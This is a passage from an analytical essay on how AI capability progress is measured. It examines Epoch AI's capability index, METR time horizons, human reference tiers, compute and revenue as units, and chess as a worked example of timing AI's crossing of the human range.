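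An ECI point also corresponds to different gains in log-odds on different tests. From Llama 2-7B to LLaMA-65B, log-odds on GSM8K rose by 1.3 for every ten ECI points. The rise on the mock contest was 3.2 for every ten points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 mini. If all tests discriminated equally, one unit of capability would add the same log-odds on each, as a rating point does in Elo's formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the ECI lacks this property because it allows discrimination to vary between tests.

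### The frontier and the bend of April 2024

Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, o1 at 143 in December 2024, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 (90% interval 159 to 166) in June 2026. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning training has risen by 6.

By mid-November 2026 the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page about an older model. That was ten or eleven points higher than in June, while a rate of 14 points a year would have added about six. Part of the difference may come from refitting the index, because Claude Opus 4.5's score also rose over those five months, from 150 to 152.

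In an earlier analysis of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI reported that progress had accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It fitted two straight lines, meeting at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on the index. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 after it, more precisely an acceleration of 85%.

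The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its extra flexibility. But 17 points can't determine its shape very precisely. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

A temporary pause might explain the bend just as well as a lasting change of pace would. In the same data, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. GPT-4 then led for roughly a year, longer than any model since, as Epoch AI notes in a separate analysis. By the end of February 2024, the best score had risen by less than one point. So AI may have been improving at nearly its later speed, stalled for a year and then resumed. The early scores are too uncertain to show which explanation is right,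 since the 109 has an interval of 89 to 116.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. When they tested their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study, and it seems reasonable to treat the April 2024 break as one of these.

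### Where the spacing comes from

All these speeds assume that ECI points are equal steps. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI, but it still treats a change in the index's slope as a change in the speed of progress.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch AI's choice of link function determines how far apart the models are. If three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on one test, the first gain is worth 1.1 units on the logistic curve and the second 1.8, so progress appears to speed up. A straight line clipped at 0 and 100% counts every percentage point equally, so the gains are 25 and 20 points and progress appears to slow down.

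Ho and colleagues fitted both curves to their data. The clipped line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, but two other standard measures of fit, AIC and BIC, favoured the logistic curve. The curves differ most near 0 and 100%, where guessing and errors in the answer keys distort the scores, so this evidence is a weak basis for choosing the spacing of the whole scale.

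Combining many tests shows how far apart models are only if every test's curve has the same shape. If the shapes can differ, we can replace each capability C with g(C), for any strictly increasing function g, and adjust the curves to predict exactly the same scores. The data then determine only the order of the models. Requiring every test to follow a logistic curve, which can only be shifted or stretched, rules out most of these replacements and makes the ECI an interval scale.

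There is little reason to expect real tests to share a shape, because test makers don't choose their mix of questions to fit Epoch AI's formula. The earlier split test, for example, has a flat stretch that no logistic curve fits.

The choice of curve probably has little effect on the overall trend. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their rank order, and concludes that another reasonable curve would give a similar chart. This supports the long rise, but gives weaker support to claims that one release was a bigger advance than another or that the slope nearly doubled in 2024.

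People's impressions of the models are one of the few outside checks on the index's spacing, and they don't match it well. In a version of the index that included older models, Ho and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, which was only 0.6 above GPT-3. But many people had found the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that data on the early models is sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller. The units may also not be equal steps in whatever impresses people.

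### Whether new tests caused the bend

Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning came out from 2024 onward, around the time of the first reasoning models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this change in the tests may have produced some or all of the acceleration.

If AI gains one unit of general knowledge and two units of reasoning every year, an index whose tests give the two equal weight rises by 1.5 units a year. If newer tests measure only reasoning, the index then rises by 2 units a year, a third faster, although neither skill is improving faster than before.

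The same source estimates that the newer tests also discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The fit is meant to correct for this, but it can do so properly only if the assumed curve is right. The penalty on extreme values also interferes with the correction by reducing the estimated ratio from about 2 to about 1.5. If the larger ratio is the true one, the index overstates recent gains by roughly a third relative to older ones. This could explain part of the bend, but not all of it.

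Epoch AI looked for the same bend in three other measures, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The bend appeared in an index made only of maths tests and in measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but not in WeirdML, a single test of unusual machine-learning problems. At first sight, this is decent support for a real acceleration.

But the maths index has the same weakness as the full one. Only one of its tests dates from before 2024, and that test discriminates 30–40% less sharply than the others. Of the three, only WeirdML is a single test throughout, so changes in the mix of tests can't bend its trend. Its straight line is therefore some evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion, though a single test could easily miss a broad change.

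The critic concedes that the pattern doesn't prove the case. Newer tests may really be sharper, and the index may correctly allow for that. Older tests may also look less sharp only because recent models all score near the maximum on them. Reasoning models did improve quickly on many tests, so at least some of the bend is probably real. But a factor of 1.85 seems too precise for a scale whose tests changed at about the same time as the models.

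### Joined tests in schools

Schools face the same problem when they measure how fast children learn over several years. A seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old can't usefully sit the same reading test, so test makers join a series of tests, each a little harder than the last, in a process called vertical scaling. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this the closest human parallel to the ECI and says it is notoriously difficult. Some methods of joining the tests make children's progress seem to speed up with age, others make it seem to slow down, and there is little evidence for which is right.

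Relabelling scores can also change whether a gap between two groups of children is growing. Suppose the typical score on a reading test rises from 20 to 38 in one group and from 10 to 30 in another. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. Squaring the scores keeps every child in the same order, but the gap now grows from 300 to 544. In 2013, Bond and Lang showed that the measured growth of the reading gap between Black and white American children in the first years of school depended on such choices of scale.

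Researchers who join school tests into one scale have much better data than Epoch AI does. A question bank for people may contain hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of test-takers. The ECI covers about 50 tests and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the tests. If the school data can't settle whether learning speeds up, it will be hard to settle the same question for AI with the ECI's much thinner data.

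### Putting people on the scale

The index has no human reference points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds them by treating groups of people as models. It collects published human scores, sorts them into tiers and uses the fit to place each tier among the AI models. Its scale has a different zero and unit from the published ECI, and GPT-5 scores 2.81 on it.

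| Human group | Capability | Date the AI trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

A committee of domain experts scores 2.97, between the individual expert and the top performer. The forecast has a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028.

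Each date is when a straight line through the best AI scores reaches a given human score, so the dates depend on the scale. The first three tiers are almost exactly one unit apart and the last is two units above the third, so the gaps between the dates are 14, 15 and 29 months. The forecast for the top performer is justified only if the units are equal.

With this index, changing the assumed link function could change even the date when AI was seen to pass a tier. Relabelling the scores normally doesn't change such a date, because the human and the AI have taken the same test. But the Lab's tiers and the AI models mostly have scores on different sets of tests, so which is ahead has to be inferred from the fit.

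The human data is also thin, with only two to four scores in most tiers. The top tier has only two scores, both 90%. One came from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on a set of hard school-contest problems, and the other from the best player at recognising countries from pictures. The forecast's interval does not account for any error in this human score. One of the skilled generalists' scores is 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing.

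#### How average people came out above experts

The table leaves out eight tests. When the Lab included them, average people came out above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

Those eight tests include puzzles and common-sense questions, some written to be easy for people and hard for AI. The index bases a test's difficulty mainly on how badly AI models do on it, so such a test counts as hard and anyone who passes it gets a high capability rating. Most of the average people's scores came from tests of this kind. The experts' scores came from difficult science exams, where they lost marks, and they had no recorded scores on the easy puzzles.

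Suppose a puzzle test has a difficulty of 3 on the AI scale and a science exam has a difficulty of 2, both with a discrimination of 1. People who score 84% on the puzzles get a capability of 4.7. Experts who score 70% on the exam get only 2.8, although they would surely do well on the puzzles too. When the Lab filled in perfect scores for the more skilled groups on tests that average people found easy, most of the expert groups moved back above the average.

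Removing the eight tests gives the expected order, but that order then can't count as evidence that the scale works. The removal also limits the dates to technical and scientific tests, and the Lab warns that matching experts on such tests doesn't mean AI can do their jobs.

### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab's researchers tried to solve this problem by giving every model and human group four abilities instead of one. Their formula is

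score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where c is the score from guessing, d is the test's difficulty, the four θs are abilities and the four a's are the weights that the test gives them. A model can now be ahead of people in science and behind them on puzzles, which a single number can't represent. The new version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version did.

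The researchers named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most. Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning covers science and maths questions, and agentic capabilities cover long tasks such as programming. The fourth covers older question-and-answer tests that nobody had run on the latest models, so the researchers made no forecast for it.

The dates varied widely across domains. In scientific knowledge, AI had already passed every human tier, including top performers, a level the single scale had dated to October 2027. In agentic work, the best models were only just reaching the skilled generalist, which the single scale had dated to February 2024, and on trend they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, AI was roughly level with skilled generalists, and on trend it would reach domain experts in spring 2027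 and top performers by mid-2028.

These dates are more informative than a single date for all skills, but they depend on more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without added constraints, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every ability and favored estimates that put each new release in a model family above the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, AI was about to pass every human tier in agentic work but was still below the average person on puzzles.

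The tiers had also changed. Olympiad medallists, who were top performers in the first version, were now classed as domain experts. The differences between the two sets of dates therefore reflect new human groups as well as new scales.

### The forecasts and research mathematics

On the single scale, the best AI still scored below the top performer in late 2026. Claude 3 Opus scores just above 1.54 on the Lab's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.81, while their ECI scores are about 127 and 150. If the two scales are linearly related, the top performer's 4.53 corresponds to an ECI a little above 180. The best model in mid-November 2026 scored 173.

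In research mathematics, AI was further along than that gap suggests. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of FrontierMath's first three tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The Lab gives its committee of experts a score of 35%, the share that the human teams at MIT solved between them. By mid-November the best score on the hardest tier was 100%, according to Epoch AI. In October OpenAI had released its batch of proofs for open Erdős problems.

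The October 2027 date, when the trend is due to reach top performers, is no guide to when AI passes the best people in a particular field. The top tier measured contest maths and recognising countries. A year before that date, AI had already produced proofs of open problems, which go beyond anything the tier measured. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model can be very capable in its own field and still get a low ECI.

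The date of a proof doesn't depend on a link function, a mix of tests or the spacing of a scale. A dated list of such proofs is therefore a better guide to when AI passes through the human range in mathematics than the point where a line on the ECI meets a human tier. The proofs don't refute the forecast for the index, which averages over many skills and could still reach 4.53 on schedule. They also don't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians at every part of research, such as choosing which problems are worth solving.

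## Using outside units: task time, compute and money

Recording the date of a proof requires no scale, but forecasting progress or claiming that it is speeding up does. Nobody can say whether ten points on a reading test represent as much skill near the top of the scale as near the bottom. One remedy is to use a unit that has meaning outside the test, such as a year of schooling or a dollar of pay. If researchers know how much schooling people with each score go on to complete, or how much they go on to earn, they can convert the scores into those units.

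Economists have converted school test scores into outside units. Suppose pupils who score 40, 50 and 60 go on to complete 12, 12.5 and 15 years of schooling on average. Both steps are 10 points, but the second is five times as large in years of schooling. Bond and Lang later returned to the reading gap between Black and white American children and converted the scores into the years of schooling they predict. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large and roughly constant across grades. Flavio Cunha and James Heckman used adult earnings as the unit instead.

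An outside unit shows how much a score matters for one outcome, which may differ from how much skill the score represents. Pupils who score 50 on a reading test may read much better than those who score 40, even if this barely affects how long they stay in school. The largest gaps between scores might also fall in different places when measured by earnings rather than by years of schooling.

### How METR times tasks

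In AI, the best-known borrowed unit is the time a person needs for a task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, uses it to give each model a time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

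P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. This is another item response model, except that each task's difficulty comes from its measured length.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI's chances on each one can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

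METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The choice of tasks affects this number. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

By spring 2026, METR's task set had few tasks hard enough to test the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace.

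METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

### One record, two shapes

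METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where the trend is close to a straight line. On a linear axis, the same trend is an exponential curve. A simpler measure, the percentage of METR's tasks that a model solves, also gives a nearly straight line. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this percentage with each model's horizon and finds that every six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

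The spread of task lengths explains this. If there are as many tasks that take one to two hours as take two to four, or four to eight, each doubling of the horizon brings about the same number of new tasks within reach. If each doubling adds 6 percentage points to the raw score, a score that rises steadily by 12 points a year corresponds to a horizon that quadruples every year.

The table shows how differently the two scales divide the record. The last row assumes a 40-hour week and comes from the newer task set, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

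| Model | Horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 133 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 293 minutes | 156 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |
| Best models in November 2026 | about 2,400 minutes | about 1,700 | 1.7 |

The choice between hours and doublings also affects how steady progress looks within the human range. Suppose the human range in some job runs from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, and an AI's horizon doubles at a steady pace. The AI is halfway through the range after half the crossing time if progress is measured in doublings, but only after 82% of that time if it is measured in hours.

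### Hours or doublings

Hours are a useful unit because time has a true zero and employers pay for labor by the hour. Another advantage is that the exponential trend is a finding, not an assumption built into METR's method. METR timed the tasks without reference to AI, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit doesn't use the models' release dates. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different absolute lengths.

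But a scale can have a true zero and still be a poor measure of skill. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, the horizon rose by 426 minutes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that if minutes are equal steps in capability, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. At 80% reliability, the update was 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe. Exponential growth always produces results like these, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined.

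The same source suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because of how human time increases with difficulty. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions find that the times multiply as the questions get harder. An adult recalls 7 × 8 somewhat faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve an exam problem that takes a doctoral student in mathematics an afternoon. Few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies human time by the same factor, then steady progress in AI ability produces exponential growth in the horizon, even though AI progress isn't accelerating.

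This argument seems strong to me as an account of why hours look so dramatic, but it doesn't make doublings correct.

It relies on a model of human response times that assumes a scale for difficulty, so it is still unclear whether the steps on that scale are even.

The argument also implies that a task's length depends on who is timed. METR's own engineers did some tasks from their codebase about ten times faster than outside contractors did. Timing faster people would shrink every horizon, but if it shrank them all by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every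 version. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

Time horizons are awkward to use as a human reference point. METR's human testers also failed some tasks, and if they were scored the way models are, their horizon would be about 1.5 hours. AI passed that level in 2025, but this doesn't mean it had become a better engineer than the testers.

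#### Where the conversion is uneven

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the time a task takes people converts evenly into difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they fitted the shape of the conversion to the data, whereas METR assumes a straight line in the logarithm of time. Their curve was nearly straight for most task lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's line did.

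Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly in log-odds, without converting it to time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published trend, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's logarithmic chart may therefore show ability in log-odds fairly well, even though its hour labels are wrong in places. If one accepts log-odds as the unit, this is a reason to compare the sizes of advances in doublings rather than hours. It is little reason to trust the chart for the week-long tasks, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between log-odds and the logarithm of task time should stay linear beyond the lengths they studied.

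### The join between short and long tasks

Time horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024, as the ECI did. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that combining two task sets may have caused this acceleration. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks come mostly from a set of single steps in software work, some of which take only seconds, and most of the others come from a set of longer projects. The share of tasks solved began to rise faster at about 25%, where models finished the first set and moved on to the second.

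Because one wrong step can ruin a long project, the longer tasks should separate stronger AIs from weaker ones more sharply than the short tasks do. The score of a steadily improving AI would then rise slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones, so its line would bend where the short tasks give way to the long ones.

A single curve seems unable to describe both the short and the long tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon, rather than raising it, by about a quarter. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops through 50% at a shorter task length.

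Nguyen and Fithian's analysis doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that all tasks discriminate equally. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which builds a similar scale from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 well with a single curve. But its human times are guesses by language models, so it is weak evidence either way. The join could explain why progress before 2024 looks slow by comparison. It can't explain the pace since then, because METR measured that almost entirely on the longer tasks.

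### A growth curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani question whether the growth is exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), they fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

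That comparison depends on the scale. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. On the plain scale, the fit depends almost entirely on the latest models. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting zero for GPT-4 instead of 4 minutes adds only 16. On the logarithmic scale, the GPT-5 error is trivial, while the GPT-4 error is infinite. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they judged each curve on the data they had fitted it to.

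They also proposed a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a language model's capability is the product of its basic training and its reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. The product can look exponential while one takes over from the other as the main source of growth. They dated the inflection point for basic training to November 2024 and the one for reasoning to June 2026. In this model, growth would level off without another breakthrough.

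Later results have ruled out the first curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 137 minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours, and even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is higher than that. The second model gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattened, but in November horizons were still doubling every few months. A new breakthrough could reconcile the theory with these results, but a forecast that allows for unlimited breakthroughs rules out very little. The warning about scales still holds, because anyone who fits a curve to horizons has to choose whether to measure errors in minutes or as percentages.

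### Surges or a rising tide

A horizon is one point on a model's success curve, and the slope of that curve matters as much for how long a crossing takes. On a steep curve, a model nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, so a worker might see AI go from useless to reliable at a given task within a few years. On a flat curve, AI improves a little at everything at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, examines which pattern fits ordinary work.

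The researchers started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and kept those where a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned each task into self-contained examples of about 150 words. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. They were not told that AI had written the answers. A rating of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better. After quality checks, the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

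The models' answers were acceptable in 60% of cases, as good as an average worker's in 50% and better in 27%. Task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.27, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 53%. On METR's data, the same calculation gave a drop of 1.08, four times as large.

Progress in success rates was also gradual. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' work that was acceptable rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Yet the length of tasks models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates.

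These two results fit together once the slope is taken into account. Mertens and colleagues model the log-odds of success as

α + δR + β log₁₀ T,

where R is the model's release date in years, T is the task's length and β is negative. To keep success constant as δR grows, log₁₀ T has to rise by δ/|β| a year. The flatter the curve, the smaller |β| is, and the further a tiny improvement moves the horizon. On a perfectly flat curve the horizon would be meaningless. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

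The table uses their formula to calculate how long the success rate on a single task takes to go from one level to another. The right-hand column combines the slope they found in METR's data with the recent doubling time of 3.5 months.

| | MIT survey | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds when a task is ten times as long | 0.27 | 1.08 |
| Doubling time of task length | 2.7 months | 3.5 months |
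| Rise in log-odds per year | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| Time from 10% to 90% success | 12 years | 4 years |
| Time from 60% to 80% success | 2.7 years | 11 months |

If a novice's work is acceptable 60% of the time and an expert's 80%, AI would take about three times as long to go from novice to expert level in the survey as on METR's tasks, even though the survey has the shorter doubling time. The doubling time alone therefore isn't enough to predict how long AI will take to get from one level to the other.

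MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) goes too far in presenting the study as a reversal of METR's account, because the two groups measured different things. METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, and agents work on them in many steps with tools. The survey asked for one written answer and left out work that involves opening files or going back and forth with colleagues. A 20-hour task condensed to 150 words may lose much of what makes it take 20 hours, which would flatten the curve.

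Mertens and colleagues checked some other explanations. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changed its slope, and people's estimates of task length would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. The subject matter doesn't explain it either, since computing and mathematical jobs in the survey had a slope of only 0.29. That leaves the format and the grading as the most likely causes. The rising tide describes AI's progress on short written answers well, but it may not describe its progress on long projects.

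The researchers project that by 2030 AI will do most of these tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because they expect computing power to grow more slowly. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, so the projection leaves out the models that have since reached week-long horizons.

### Compute as a ruler

Computing power, or compute, is another appealing unit because it has a true zero, anyone can count it, and many programs perform better with more of it. Suppose a game-playing program gains 60 rating points each time its compute doubles. Crossing a human range of 1,200 points then takes 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase in compute. That would take 40 years if compute doubles every two years, or ten years if it doubles every six months.

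Compute measures how much computation a particular kind of program needs to reach a given level of skill. If the program gains 100 rating points per doubling of compute among beginners but only 30 among masters, the top of the range looks wider when measured in compute than in rating points. The compute figures don't show which measure describes it better. Better algorithms also change how much compute a program needs. Researchers allow for this with effective compute, the amount that an older method would have needed to get the same result. A program that is ten times as efficient has ten times the effective compute on the same hardware, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that this doesn't make it ten times as capable.

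Forecasting when AI will cross the human range requires converting compute into human skill, and the forecast is sensitive to the conversion rate. The AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, measures AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run) in standard deviations of human researchers, and assumes a slope for how fast that rises with effective compute. In spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo put the slope at 3.0 and his colleague Eli Lifland put it at 2.1. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a slope of 3.0 gives one year from the automation of coding to superintelligence, and a slope of 2.1 gives 1.75 years.

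At the lower slope, AI needs 43% more growth in effective compute for the same gain in taste, but the whole passage takes 75% longer. This is because better taste speeds up research in the model, which increases effective compute, so a small difference in slope compounds. We don't have a long record of AI research taste from which to estimate the slope. Measuring taste in standard deviations also assumes that a standard deviation means the same among the best researchers as among average ones.

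The same two forecasters disagreed by a much larger factor about task time. Kokotajlo thought AI would need an 80% horizon of one year to automate coding, while Lifland thought it would need 125 years. Switching from Kokotajlo's estimate to Lifland's delayed the date by only 14 months, because a 125-fold difference is about seven doublings and the doublings get faster in the model. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research during 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

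### Money and measured productivity

Money has the clearest meaning of these units. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, however large or small the gain in skill. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* considers economic measures the least bad option for this reason.

As a measure of skill, though, money exaggerates differences at the top of the range. The best footballers earn many times as much as ordinary professionals, but Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast or kick the ball ten times as hard. Small advantages bring in large sums when the winner takes most of the prize. An AI that moves from slightly behind the best human to slightly ahead could likewise take over a market while hardly improving. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt new tools, and extrapolating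 its growth gives odd results. One commenter on the same essay calculated that Anthropic's revenue was on course to equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Productivity is closer to skill, because it compares the work people do with and without a tool. It has not risen in line with task time. While task-time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. Engineers may have needed time to learn the tools, or the tests may have left out what slows real projects down.

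A more recent experiment found a larger effect. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure is a ratio of human working times and doesn't depend on an assumed curve, but it applies to only one task and one target. The models might have differed very little on an easier target, and the Opus 4.6 group might never have reached a harder one.

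Estimates for whole companies rest on more judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the published version. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Calling progress "twice as fast" again requires an even scale, because someone has to decide how much progress each model represents. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that a moderate rise in ECI points had brought a large increase in the amount of research work AI could do.

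Employers can also ask whether a model's work is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included a similar test, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A standard like this can serve as a human reference point without a unit, provided that the tasks and graders stay the same until a model meets it.

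## Timing a crossing step by step, with chess as the example

Chess has an unusually long record of AI passing one human level after another, and people who argue about the speed of such crossings keep returning to it. It also shares most of its faults with other records, which makes it good practice. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the two reference points.
2. Date each passing by the last result below the level and the first one above it.
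3. State which people and machines the results compare, and under what conditions.
4. Plot the record on at least two scales.
5. Find where each scale stops registering improvement.
6. Go back to an earlier date and work out what each scale would have forecast.

### From 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 49 years. The range starts at a beginner's rating of 800, which a program had supposedly reached by 1957. It ends at the highest human rating, which in 2006 was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Rybka 1.2 passed that in the same year with 2902. Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882, from 2014, is also below 2902, so using it instead would give the same end date.

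The early figure is much less well supported than the late one. It comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec (*Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*), which shows ratings rising steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. AI Impacts could not find where he got the numbers. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, which is hard to believe because the first complete chess program dates from about 1957. Estimates for the 1950s and 1960s commonly fall between 800 and 1200.

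From 1984 the data are much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played thousands of games between programs on standard home hardware and published a rating list until 2023. (Many people know these numbers from a chart by Our World in Data. According to Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), its staff copied the values up to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video.)

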